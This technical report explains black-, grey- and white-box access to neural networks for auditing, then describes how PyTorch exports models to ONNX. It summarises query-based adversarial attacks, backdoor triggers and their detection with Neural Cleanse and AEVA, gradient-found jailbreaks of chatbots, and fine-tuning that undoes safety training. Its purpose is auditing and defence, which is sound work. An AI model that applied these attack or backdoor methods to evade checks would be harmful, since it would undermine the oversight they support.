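# Black-Box and White-Box Access to Deployed Neural Networks, and Why ONNX Export Needs the Model Itself

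## What black-box and white-box access to a neural network mean

A neural network is a mathematical function that chains together many simple operations, with numerical settings learned from examples. Phones use small ones to sort messages and recognise faces, and chatbots run on very large ones. People who did not build a network often need to examine it. An auditor may want to know whether it discriminates, or an investigator may want to know why it misread a road sign before a crash. What they can find out depends on how much access they have. With black-box access they can only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access gives them the network itself, so they can read, run and change every part of it. Most real arrangements fall between the two.

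### The parts of a network

Engineers call the simple operations operators. One operator multiplies its inputs by a table of numbers, another adds a constant, and another applies a fixed rule to each number. A common rule is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so ReLU(−3) = 0 and ReLU(3) = 3. The computation graph consists of the operators and the connections that carry data between them. The weights are the numbers that training has set, including the added constants, which are called biases. The activations are the intermediate values the network computes from an input. The gradient is the rate at which the output (or an error score) changes as each input or weight changes.

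Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Zen*, write this inventory down formally. A network's mathematical representation is MR = (T, W, B, L, G), where T is the set of tensors (arrays of numbers), W the weights, B the biases, L the types of layer, and G a directed graph without loops. They then add a second half, PR = (C, F, R): the classes, functions and data structures of the code that carries out each layer. That half is easy to forget, because software frameworks such as PyTorch already come with code for ReLU and the other standard operators. If a designer has invented an operator, though, somebody who holds the graph and every weight still cannot run the network without the code for it. (The same gap causes trouble for ONNX, an open file format for networks.)

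### Two networks that differ in one place

Take two tiny networks whose input x runs from 0 to 100:

f(x) = ReLU(x)

g(x) = ReLU(x) + 1000·ReLU(x − 99.9)

The network for g has two units, which both take x as input. The first multiplies x by 1, adds a bias of 0, and applies ReLU. The second does the same with a bias of −99.9. The network then multiplies the first result by 1 and the second by 1000, and adds them. A network with the same graph computes f if the second unit's final weight is 0 instead of 1000. The two networks then differ in a single number, and someone who had the graph without the weights could not tell them apart.

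| Input x | f(x) | Second unit before ReLU | Second unit after ReLU | g(x) | Slope of g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 50 | −49.9 | 0 | 50 | 1 |
| 99 | 99 | −0.9 | 0 | 99 | 1 |
| 99.95 | 99.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 149.95 | 1001 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 200 | 1001 |

The networks agree at x = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, but at x = 100, f gives 100 and g gives 200. Someone who can read the weights sees the second unit immediately. With only query access, each query chosen uniformly at random has a 0.1/100, or 0.1%, chance of landing above 99.9. The chance that n queries all miss that range is 0.999ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 2,995.

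A tester who tried the ends of the range first would catch g with one query, but three ReLU units can make a spike anywhere in the middle, as narrow as its maker likes. Moving the threshold in g to 99.99 and raising the weight to 10,000 keeps g(100) at 200 but raises the number of random queries needed to about 30,000. An auditor who does not know the width cannot say in advance how many queries are enough. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries gives no guarantee about a black-box system without additional assumptions. If the auditor somehow knew, for example, that the output never rises by more than 2 for each unit of input, the answer of 99 at x = 99 would rule out 200 at x = 100, because the output there could be at most 101.

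The most useful internal value here is the second unit's value just before ReLU. It is −49.9 at x = 50 and −48.9 at x = 51, and anyone can work out from those two queries where the unit switches on. The unit's activation after ReLU is 0 for every input up to 99.9, which might make an auditor curious about an idle unit but does not locate the threshold. The gradient at x = 50 is 1 in both networks, so it does not distinguish them.

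It also helps that g has only six weights. The drone vision model in Oygenblik and colleagues' worked case has 9.3 million, too many to read one by one. An auditor with white-box access to a network of that size still needs methods for analyzing it.

### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues took the black, grey and white labels from security and software testing, and added two of their own.

**Black-box access** lets a person design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. The system need not be the version released to the public. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes querying a version without safety training, or one with its safety filters off. Such versions are more revealing, but the access is still black-box because the evaluator only queries them.

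**Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as some activations or the probabilities behind an answer. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each possible next token i, it computes a raw score zᵢ, called the logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The system then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. With these, a user can tell whether a "yes" had a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, which the text alone doesn't show.

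Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, number the many degrees of grey-box access for their experiments. Level 0 is the output alone, level 1 adds the raw scores, level 2 adds the activations of the last hidden layer (the one nearest the output), and each further level adds the layer before it, back to the first. They describe the highest level as white-box, but it is still grey-box by Casper and colleagues' definition because the auditor sees every activation but no weights. The missing weights can matter, as the example of the idle second unit in g shows.

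Casper and colleagues describe **de facto white-box access** as very light grey-box access. The auditor can run any analysis on the internals through a controlled interface, but cannot copy the weights. An auditor of g might submit a program that lists every unit with a large negative bias, and receive the list. Under one proposal, auditors develop their tests on a mock model, and the developer then runs those tests on the real one. Such an interface is hard to design because answers that look harmless can be combined to recover the weights. Suppose the interface reveals that at x = 100 the second unit's activation is 0.1 and its contribution to the output is 100. Dividing the contribution by the activation gives the secret weight, 1000. Casper and colleagues warn about this kind of reconstruction and regard the design of secure, flexible interfaces as an open research problem.

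**White-box access** is full access to the system: its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). Unlike de facto white-box access, it lets the user copy the system.

**Outside-the-box access** covers information about how the system was built and deployed, such as training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the results of internal tests. An auditor can have a lot of it with or without the weights. For g, it might be the only way to learn where the second unit came from. An auditor can see the unit in the weights, but either a saboteur or an odd batch of training data could have produced it. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, a guide to the traces that AI systems leave for investigators, note that a model's behaviour alone rarely settles whether someone introduced a property deliberately.

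### Other uses of the same words

Authors define these categories differently, so it is risky to compare two studies by their labels. If an investigator has every weight of a model but none of its training data, Casper and colleagues call this white-box access. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its classification of attacks on machine learning, calls it grey-box and reserves "white-box" for full knowledge, including the training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, also include training data and the training pipeline in white-box access, though they call their categories idealised and acknowledge that real access often comes in fragments. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines white-box access as covering weights, training procedure and source code, but typically not training data.

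The meaning of "grey-box" also varies. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to a deployed system's logs, prompts, stored documents and records of an AI agent's actions, but not to the model's weights. In their running example, a financial advice firm's rented AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and the firm is the typical grey-box investigator. In Casper and colleagues' terms, the firm has black-box access to the model and a good deal of outside-the-box information.

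Fine-tuning on one's own data may be the technique that sources classify least consistently. Casper and colleagues treat it as white-box, Charnock and colleagues treat it as grey-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies it as outside-the-box access.

A person's job also does not determine which kind of access they have. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, classify regulators as having grey-box or white-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's typical black-box investigator, however, is a regulator who arrives after the event and has only inputs and outputs.

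The rest of this report uses these terms as Casper and colleagues define them, but extends grey-box access to include logs of a model's use, because investigators often have those and little else. Training data, source code and internal test results still count as outside-the-box information.

### How a deployed model meets an outsider

An outsider's initial level of access depends largely on whether the model runs on the provider's server, the user's device, or both.

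With a **remote service**, the graph, weights and activations all stay on the provider's machines. An outsider gets answers and, from some services, log-probabilities. The appendix of *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a paper on watermarking language models, lists documented limits of 20 top alternatives per token for OpenAI's and Google Gemini's interfaces and 5 for supported models in Alibaba's Qwen family.

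Staeves and colleagues point out that a chatbot user deals with a larger system that checks inputs before the model runs and processes outputs afterwards, so the answers do not come straight from the network. Suppose a service offering g accepted only whole numbers and capped every answer at 100. The input x = 100, the only whole number that would otherwise distinguish g from f, would then return 100, as it does for f. The network behind the interface can also change without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* lists further training, weight compression, new hidden instructions and different hardware among the changes that can alter a service's outputs, so two queries a week apart may not reach the same model.

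**A file inside an app.** A phone app that works without a connection has to include its model file. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI on phones, reports that such files hold the network's structure, trained weights, operators and required input and output shapes, often with extras such as a vocabulary. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) says that Android apps typically keep them in the *assets* folder or among the raw resources. Anyone who can extract and read a complete file has the graph and the weights, which is very close to white-box access. The file may not include the app's own handling of the data. For example, if an app halves every reading before passing it to g, the input never exceeds 50 and the second unit never fires, but nobody could learn this from the model file.

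Some files reveal only part of this. Apple's Core ML uses a self-contained format that holds both architecture and weights, and also a compiled bundle for which no public decompiler exists. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files and related items from Apple's operating systems and found unencrypted learned parameters in 368 of them. That count is slightly uncertain because their program checked separate weight files by sampling them, and 43 of the 281 it flagged passed only on samples in which every number was the same. A readable list of parameters such as 1, 1, 0, −99.9, 1, 1000 gives some hints about the model, but without the graph a reader has to guess what each number multiplies.

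Special compilers can turn a network into machine code for a particular chip, after which there may be no separate model file with a labelled graph. The program still needs access to the weights, because it could not compute g without 99.9 and 1000, but nothing marks one as a bias and the other as a multiplier. The operators have become sequences of processor instructions. An outsider with the program therefore has all the information needed to compute the outputs, but interpreting it takes skilled work. *NeuroDeX* (2025) belongs to a line of research that tries to reverse the compilation. *NeuroScope*, by Wu, Zou and colleagues, reports doing so for a proprietary network compiled with a closed-source compiler. It describes the attacks that this made possible as grey-box, which suggests that a decompiled model may fall short of the original.

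Some networks keep adjusting their weights after release. According to *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024), for example, Apple's Face ID retrains on new pictures after the user enters the correct PIN. Agyemang and colleagues found eleven model bundles in Apple's software with a setting that permits retraining on the device. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to limit the risk of biased outputs feeding back into later inputs.

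Investigators face a problem because each device ends up with its own weights. Suppose a manufacturer ships f, in the version with a spare second path, and later training on one device changes that path's final weight from 0 to 1000. The device now runs g. If the manufacturer hands over its original file in good faith, the investigator has complete white-box access to f, including the graph and every weight, but not to g. The changed weight exists only on the device, perhaps only in its working memory.

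## What an auditor can compute with queries and with internals

Most auditing methods can only find failures. Random sampling can also bound how often failures happen, and an auditor with the weights can sometimes prove that a failure can't happen for any possible input. The number of queries needed ranges from a few dozen to several million.

### Test sets and manual probing

The simplest query method is a test set, a collection of inputs with known right answers. If the auditor draws these inputs at random from the ones users send, 3,000 passes in a row are good evidence that the model fails on fewer than 0.1% of user inputs, by the same arithmetic that gave 2,995 queries for g. But this result offers no protection against someone who looks for the failure on purpose, since anyone who knows about x = 100 can get 200 from g every time.

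Casper and colleagues add that the evaluator's choice of inputs biases the result, and that a developer who knows the tests can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

In manual probing, people write inputs that they suspect will cause trouble. This requires only an interface to the model, and Casper and colleagues count human-guided prompts among the most effective attacks on language models. It doesn't help with failures that nobody would guess. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) whose trigger is a passphrase such as a random string. Testers are unlikely to guess such a string, since there are about 141 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters.

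### What a gradient costs

Suppose an auditor of an image classifier wants an adversarial example, a picture altered so slightly that a person barely notices, but which the network labels wrongly. Searching for one works better than guessing if each try shows how to change the picture next. The gradient provides this direction by giving, for every colour value in the picture, the rate at which raising it makes the wrong label more likely. With the graph and weights, a computer can calculate all these rates together by running the network forward on the picture and then applying the chain rule backwards from output to input. For g at x = 99.95, the backward pass multiplies the weights along each active path and adds the results, which gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 1000 = 1001.

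An auditor with only queries has to nudge the inputs and watch the output. The forward-difference estimate for input i is

∂F/∂xᵢ ≈ (F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x)) / h

where F is the network's score for the wrong label, h is a small number, and eᵢ changes input i alone. For g this takes two queries, so internals save next to nothing. A 224×224 colour picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs, and the estimate takes 150,529 queries, one for each input and one for the unchanged picture. With internals it takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

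*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) calculates that estimating one gradient by nudging each input value up and down would take 536,406 model evaluations for a 299×299 image. At 20 milliseconds per evaluation, that is about three hours, and an attack can need hundreds of gradients. Their method therefore adjusts a few input values at a time, starting with the ones that matter most.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, saved far more by giving up on the exact gradient. They add random noise u to the whole picture, query both x + σu and x − σu, where σ sets the strength of the noise, and use the difference to estimate the slope in that direction. The average over n such directions,

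∇P ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

points roughly uphill, which is good enough for a search. If the service returns only a label, they start from a picture that already has the wanted label and blend the original back in. At each step they make many noisy copies and use the share that keep the wanted label in place of the missing probability.

The table gives their results for attacks on Inception-v3, an image classifier. Each attack tried to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label. The last column uses a price they quote from the image-recognition company Clarifai, at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500.

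| What each query returns | Attacks that succeeded | Median queries | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 | $22 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $113 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,500 |

A complete attack in the first row uses about 1/46 of the queries that Chen and colleagues counted for one full gradient. Ilyas and colleagues call all three settings black-box. Under Casper and colleagues' definitions, only the last is black-box, because the other two use probabilities, which count as grey-box information. Access to those probabilities can reduce the number of queries more than 200-fold.

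Other searches don't use gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by laying faint vertical stripes over the picture. It then repeatedly picks a random square, shifts its colours as far as the limit allows, and keeps the change if the right label's lead shrinks. The squares get smaller over time. Squares work well because many image networks process pictures in small square patches. On one network, the attack took 73 queries on average with squares and 339 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels. Across three standard networks, the average ranged from 31 to 197 queries. These attacks accepted any wrong label, which is easier than producing a chosen one, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

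*Square Attack* also gives an example of internals leading a tester astray. Some networks have gradients that point in unhelpful directions, often as a side effect of training meant to make them robust. On one such network for reading handwritten digits, a standard gradient attack with 100 restarts left 36.0% of the pictures correctly classified. A single run of the square search, at the same limit on the size of the change, left 2.4%. An auditor who relied on gradients would have reported a far sturdier network than the real one. (An auditor with internals can run the square search too, of course, so this counts against a method rather than against white-box access.)

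An auditor who can't see inside the target model can compute gradients on a surrogate instead. *Prior Convictions* (2018) describes the usual method, in which the attacker sends the target many synthetic inputs, trains a substitute network on its answers, finds adversarial examples for the substitute, and tries them on the target. Ilyas and colleagues caution that such examples don't always transfer, especially if the attacker wants one particular wrong label. When they do, the attacker needs far fewer queries. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (Juuti, Atli and Asokan, 2019) reports an attack on Google's commercial image service that needed about 500 queries, compared with about 20,000 in earlier work.

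A surrogate can only reproduce behavior that its training queries elicited, though. One trained on g's answers to the whole numbers from 0 to 99 would probably learn f, and even a perfect analysis of that surrogate would find nothing wrong.

### Reconstructing a backdoor trigger

A backdoor trigger, such as a sticker that makes a network label every face as Bill Gates, works on nearly any picture, while an adversarial example only has to fool the network on one. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to look for backdoors. In a network with a backdoor, a small change is enough to push every picture to the attacker's label, while pushing them all to any other label should take a much larger change. The method needs the network's gradients and a set of correctly labelled clean pictures.

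They describe a possible trigger by a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern Δ, which gives the colours. Stamping it on a picture x gives

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

so the pattern replaces the pixel where m = 1 and leaves it alone where m = 0. For each label t, the program then searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(t, F(x′)) + λ·|m|

over the clean pictures. The first term is the network's error if the right answer were t, and |m| is the sum of the mask values, so a large trigger pays a penalty. The program adjusts λ as it goes, so that the trigger keeps working on more than 99% of the pictures.

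This gives one trigger size per label, and an outlier test checks whether any is suspiciously small. Suppose five labels need triggers of size 12, 80, 90, 100 and 110. The median is 90, and the distances from it are 78, 10, 0, 10 and 20. The median of those distances is 10, which the test multiplies by 1.4826 to put it on the scale of a standard deviation. The label with size 12 scores 78 / 14.826, or about 5.3. Wang and colleagues flag any label that scores above 2 and has a trigger smaller than the median.

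All six infected networks tested scored above 3, and their clean versions all scored below 2. The test also wrongly flagged 23 uninfected labels in one infected face-recognition network and one in another. It took 14.6 seconds per label on one graphics processor, or 5.2 hours for a network with 1,283 labels. Dropping unpromising labels early cut the total to 1.3 hours.

The search may recover a different trigger from the one the attacker used. In one network, the original trigger had a size of 3,481, while the reconstruction had a size of 311 and appeared in a different part of the image. The reconstruction is enough to show that the network has a weakness, but an investigator shouldn't present it as the attacker's trigger.

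The later paper *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search can settle on a poor solution and miss the kind of backdoor it was built to find. The search can also raise a false alarm by producing a nearly perfect trigger for a clean label. For "airplane", the reconstructed trigger looked like an airplane. A survey, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), notes that the method assumes the trigger covers a small area of the picture.

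Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, set out to find backdoors from labels alone. Estimating Neural Cleanse's gradient from labels is hard, because a label changes only at the boundary between two classes, and an auditor can't easily keep every stamped picture near it. They replaced the shared trigger with a separate change μ for each picture, and minimise

ℓ(t, F(x + μ)) + λ·|μ|

The two problems are closely related. If μ = m·Δ, the stamped picture equals x + μ − m·x, and the last term makes little difference when the mask is small. In an infected network, most of μ falls on the trigger's pixels, while in a clean one it spreads out. Guo and colleagues proved a version of this for two simpler kinds of model, as the number of poisoned training examples goes to infinity. For deep networks, they rely on experiments.

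The program blends each picture with one from class t until the result sits on the decision boundary. It then adds random noise many times, weights each noise sample +1 if the model returns label t and −1 if not, and uses the weighted average as its estimate of the gradient. It records the largest single value in μ, called the peak. One peak isn't conclusive, since 47% of peaks from infected labels fell within the range of clean ones. If the peaks are independent, the chance that six from an infected label all fall within that range is 0.47⁶, or about 1%, so the program takes the largest of many. It adds these maxima over all the starting classes and runs the same kind of outlier test with a threshold of 4.

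With ten labels, 40 pictures per class and 200 noisy copies per gradient, the detector needs 10 × 9 × 40 × 200 = 720,000 queries to take one step for each suspected label on every picture from the other nine classes. It also works less well on large triggers and on networks with several infected labels, but it performed nearly as well as Neural Cleanse in the paper that introduced it.

### Bounds on every possible output

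None of these methods can show that a failure doesn't exist, but interval bound propagation sometimes can. It computes lower and upper bounds on the values at every step of the network for a whole range of inputs. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) used it to train networks that come with such guarantees.

An auditor finds the highest value of a weighted sum by setting each input to the top of its range if its weight is positive and to the bottom if its weight is negative, then adding the bias to the sum. For the lowest value, the auditor swaps top and bottom. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to each end of a range gives the ends of the output range.

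When x ranges from 0 to 100, the first unit of g outputs a value between 0 and 100. The second unit lies between −99.9 and 0.1 before ReLU, and between 0 and 0.1 after it. The final sum therefore lies between 0 and 100 + 1000 × 0.1 = 200. For f, the same steps give a maximum of 100. Testing either function on whole numbers from 0 to 99 produces no output above 99. If the auditor narrows the range to 0 to 99, the second unit stays below zero before ReLU, and the upper bound for g drops to 99. The auditor can therefore tell, without running any test inputs, that any output above 99 must come from an input between 99 and 100.

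The bound for g happens to be exact. For a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0, interval arithmetic gives a range from −100 to 100 because it treats the two terms as if they could vary independently. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) reports that bounds widen in this way and often become useless on deep networks.

Splitting the input range in half narrows the computed range to between −50 and 50, and splitting it into a hundred slices narrows it to between −1 and 1. But halving the range of every input in a 224×224 colour picture once makes 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ pieces. *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes verification as involving NP-hard problems, for which no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

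The plain version takes very little compute, equivalent to four runs of the network according to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022). Tighter methods that track how values depend on one another need a number of runs proportional to the number of inputs, much like estimating a gradient from queries.

### Activations and further training

Most such bounds don't scale to large networks, so auditors also study what activations represent. A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. If a is the list of activations in one layer, the probe computes σ(w·a + c), where σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. Training sets w and c using labelled examples. A probe for a layer of 4,096 activations has only 4,097 parameters.

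Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users according to their politics. Testing conversations can show only that no flattery appeared in those conversations. They argue that if no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model won't treat the two differently. The logic is sound, but this result is unlikely, because after a model processes "I am a conservative", its activations will almost certainly contain some trace of it. A probe that finds this trace doesn't show that the model uses the information, so the question remains open. If a linear probe fails, that may only mean that the model stores the information in a more complicated form.

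Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require anyone to choose a property in advance. It is a second network that turns a layer's activations into a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and too many active features. A researcher then looks at the inputs that activate a feature and gives it a name, such as "legal language". The name is a guess that further experiments have to test.

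Probes and autoencoders both learn from sampled inputs, so they can miss the same behavior that a test set misses. If either were trained on g's activations for the whole numbers from 0 to 99, it would learn nothing about the second unit, which is inactive on all of those inputs.

An auditor can get around this by changing activations directly, which Casper and colleagues call a latent space attack. Setting the second unit's activation to 0.1 while x = 50 raises the output of g from 50 to 150, which reveals the unit's effect before the auditor knows what input activates it. But setting it to 5 gives 5,050, which no permitted input can produce, so the auditor still has to find out whether a real input can cause a failure found this way.

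An auditor can use fine-tuning to test for abilities that a developer has suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. If a dangerous skill returns after a few examples, the model probably already had it. If it doesn't return, the auditor knows only that this training run failed to bring it out. A long run can also teach the model something new, so a careful auditor would fine-tune a model that never had the skill on the same examples and compare the results.

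### The argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues conclude that queries alone cannot support a rigorous audit. There are too many possible inputs to try, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter. They can't study the parts of a system separately, their explanations of individual decisions are often wrong, and they learn little about how to fix the problems they find. With white-box access, evaluators can run stronger attacks, inspect the model's internal mechanisms, and fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues also worry that a weak audit can give the public false confidence, and they want every audit to state what access the auditors had.

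Their table of techniques by access, slightly condensed, looks like this.

| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test sets, manual attacks, transferred attacks, gradient-free search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks guided by output probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gradient-based attacks, and hybrids with other attacks | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
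| Latent space attacks, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review of development methods, data and source code; tests that complement the developer's own | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Copying the weights | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The table is a little too strict about grey-box access, since an auditor who receives activations can train a probe.

A table like this shows which methods an auditor could run, but the evidence that they work is uneven. Simple arithmetic shows that true gradients take less computation than gradients estimated from queries, while the fine-tuning results come from experiments. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading chatbots of the time, came from gradient searches on open models. These attacks show how powerful gradients are, but the attackers had no access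 to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude 2.

Their claim that many query attacks are inefficient versions of white-box ones fits Chen's and Ilyas's methods well, but not the square search, which never estimates a gradient. They concede that some black-box attacks are competitive, particularly against language models, and argue that the two kinds find different failures. Query methods often produce prompts in ordinary language, while gradient searches produce gibberish that no human tester would think to type.

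The least proven use of internals is to give firm assurances by understanding a network's mechanisms. Casper and colleagues cite thorough accounts of how networks do simple tasks, but call scaling them up an open challenge. Interval bounds do give such assurances, but mostly for networks that are small or trained with the bounds in mind. Banerjee and Aarne, writing two years later about sabotaged models, still describe both behavioural tests and the analysis of weights as significantly underdeveloped.

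The argument is best read as a claim about what auditors should be able to try. An auditor with full access to a model can do everything a query-only auditor can, and more, except where an interface hides or alters something. Measuring how much more they actually find requires experiments that give auditors different levels of access to the same language model.

### The case for testing from outside

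That exception matters because an auditor who receives only the weights cannot see a chatbot's filters or hidden instructions. For the service that caps g's answers at 100, such an auditor would report a dangerous output of 200 that no user can get. Queries to the live service correctly show what users face today.

Query tests also need no theory of the system's internals. An auditor can give the same loan applications to a neural network, a simple scoring formula or a human clerk and compare the results directly. Failures need little interpretation. If two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex get different answers, anyone can read the pair and repeat the test, as long as the system hasn't changed. Interpreting a probe's result, by contrast, requires an argument about what a direction in the activations means.

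Google argued to the European Union in 2021 that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better way to check an AI system's performance than access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated, and as a general rule it is. Google is partly right about source code, because without the weights it reveals little of what a neural network has learned. But that doesn't show that queries are better than access to the weights. Queries to the capped version of g show that users are safe from 200 at the moment, but only an auditor who has also seen the network knows that this depends entirely on the cap.

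## How ONNX export works and why it needs the model itself

An auditor who is allowed to see the network still needs it in a form their tools can read. PyTorch, TensorFlow and other frameworks each store networks in their own way, and ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a common file format that many programs accept. An exporter makes an ONNX file by translating the network operator by operator, so it needs the network itself. It can't work from queries alone, because they return only the network's answers and not its operators.

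### What an ONNX file contains

The ONNX specification defines a container called a model, which holds the graph, version numbers, the name of the tool that wrote the file, and a list of the operator sets the graph relies on. The graph contains a list of nodes. Each node calls one operator on named inputs and names its outputs, and two nodes are connected when the output name of one appears among the inputs of the other. The graph also holds the weights as named arrays called initializers.

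Network g from the first section, ReLU(x) + 1000·ReLU(x − 99.9), needs three initializers:

| Initializer | Shape | Values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W1 | 1 × 2 | 1, 1 |
| B1 | 2 | 0, −99.9 |
| W2 | 2 × 1 | 1, 1000 |

It also needs four nodes. The last two columns aren't part of the file, and show what each node computes for two inputs.

| Operator | Inputs | Output | At x = 50 | At x = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
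| MatMul | x, W1 | a | 50, 50 | 100, 100 |
| Add | a, B1 | b | 50, −49.9 | 100, 0.1 |
| Relu | b | c | 50, 0 | 100, 0.1 |
| MatMul | c, W2 | y | 50 | 200 |

A real file would probably return 199.9985 for x = 100. PyTorch normally stores weights as 32-bit numbers, and the nearest one to 99.9 is about 99.9000015. The weight of 1000 then magnifies the error. The original PyTorch network would have the same error, so the export didn't cause it. Still, anyone who compares a file with a live system should expect small differences.

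The file contains the name "Relu" but no code for computing it. The runtime, which is the program that runs the file, supplies that code. ONNX's versioning rules describe operators as abstract interfaces, a contract between whoever wrote the model and whoever runs it. Both must mean the same thing by "Relu", so ONNX never changes the behaviour of a stable operator after publishing it. A change in behaviour requires a new version of the operator in a new operator set, and every file lists the sets it uses by domain (roughly, the publisher) and version number.

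A designer who needs an operator outside the standard set can define it as a function or use a custom operator. A function is an operator defined in terms of other operators. For example, the file for g could define a function called Spike that subtracts 99.9, applies Relu and multiplies by 1000. A runtime without built-in support for Spike can still run it by carrying out those steps. For a custom operator, such as com.acme.FastConv, the file gives only a domain and name, so the runtime needs code for it from somewhere else.

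### How PyTorch exports a network

PyTorch's export command takes one or more example inputs and a model object, which is the network in the computer's memory, including its code and weights. The current exporter has been the default since PyTorch 2.9, according to its reference page, *torch.export-based ONNX Exporter* (2025).

The exporter first captures the graph by running the network's Python code with every tensor replaced by a fake one, which has a shape and a number type but no values. PyTorch's *torch.export Programming Model* (2024) explains that wrappers around these fake tensors record each operation. For g, they record "multiply by W1, add B1, apply ReLU, multiply by W2".

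This record is the same whether the example input is 50 or 100. The exporter gets the second unit, its threshold and its weight without finding an input that switches the unit on.

There are three ways to get the graph, and the exporter tries them in a fixed order:

1. If the user has already captured the graph in PyTorch's own format, an ExportedProgram, the exporter uses it as it is.
2. Otherwise it tries the capture with fake tensors described above, which PyTorch calls non-strict.
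3. If that fails, it tries strict capture, in which PyTorch analyses the Python code symbolically without running it.

If all of these fail, the user gets an error and no file. An earlier reference page, PyTorch's *TorchDynamo-based ONNX Exporter* (2025), listed two more attempts, with a warning that the last was the most unsound. Neither is on the current list, and version 2.11 also removed the option to fall back on the older exporter automatically. This is better for an auditor, because an error does less harm than a file that computes something different from the model.

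An if-statement shows how that can happen. Suppose a programmer writes g as "return x, but if x is above 99.9, return x + 1000·(x − 99.9)". The current exporter stops at the "if" because the fake x has no value to compare with 99.9. The programmer has to rewrite the line with a special operator that records both branches. The older exporter, which users can still select, runs the network once on a real input and records only the operations that run. If that input is 50, the exported file would simply return x. This matches f for inputs from 0 to 100, so the spike is lost without an error. PyTorch's *TorchScript-based ONNX Exporter*, the documentation for the older tool, warns that the exporter doesn't capture behaviour that changes with the input data, and recommends examining the exported model.

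After capture, the exporter breaks complicated operators into simpler ones. According to PyTorch's *torch.export* (2025), a newly captured graph can contain any of about 3,000 operators, and the fullest breakdown reduces that set to about 180. The exporter then looks up an ONNX translation for each operator in the graph. PyTorch's ReLU becomes a Relu node. A linear layer, which multiplies and adds, can become a single Gemm node, so an exported g might have fewer than four nodes and still compute the same function.

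If an operator has no translation, the export stops with the message "No decompositions registered for", followed by the operator's name. The user can then write a translation by hand. PyTorch's tutorial *Extending the ONNX Exporter Operator Support* gives the example of a custom operator that adds a number to itself and rounds the result. The user tells the exporter to write this as Add followed by Round, and the export succeeds.

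Finally, the exporter stores the weights as initializers and simplifies the graph, for example by precomputing anything that depends only on constants. It also attaches notes to the nodes, which can include the original name of a weight and the file name, line number and text of the source code that produced a node. These details could help an investigator trace where a model came from. The specification also requires a domain that identifies the responsible organisation, which would help more, but the models printed in PyTorch's tutorial leave it blank.

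### What happens if the model is on someone else's server

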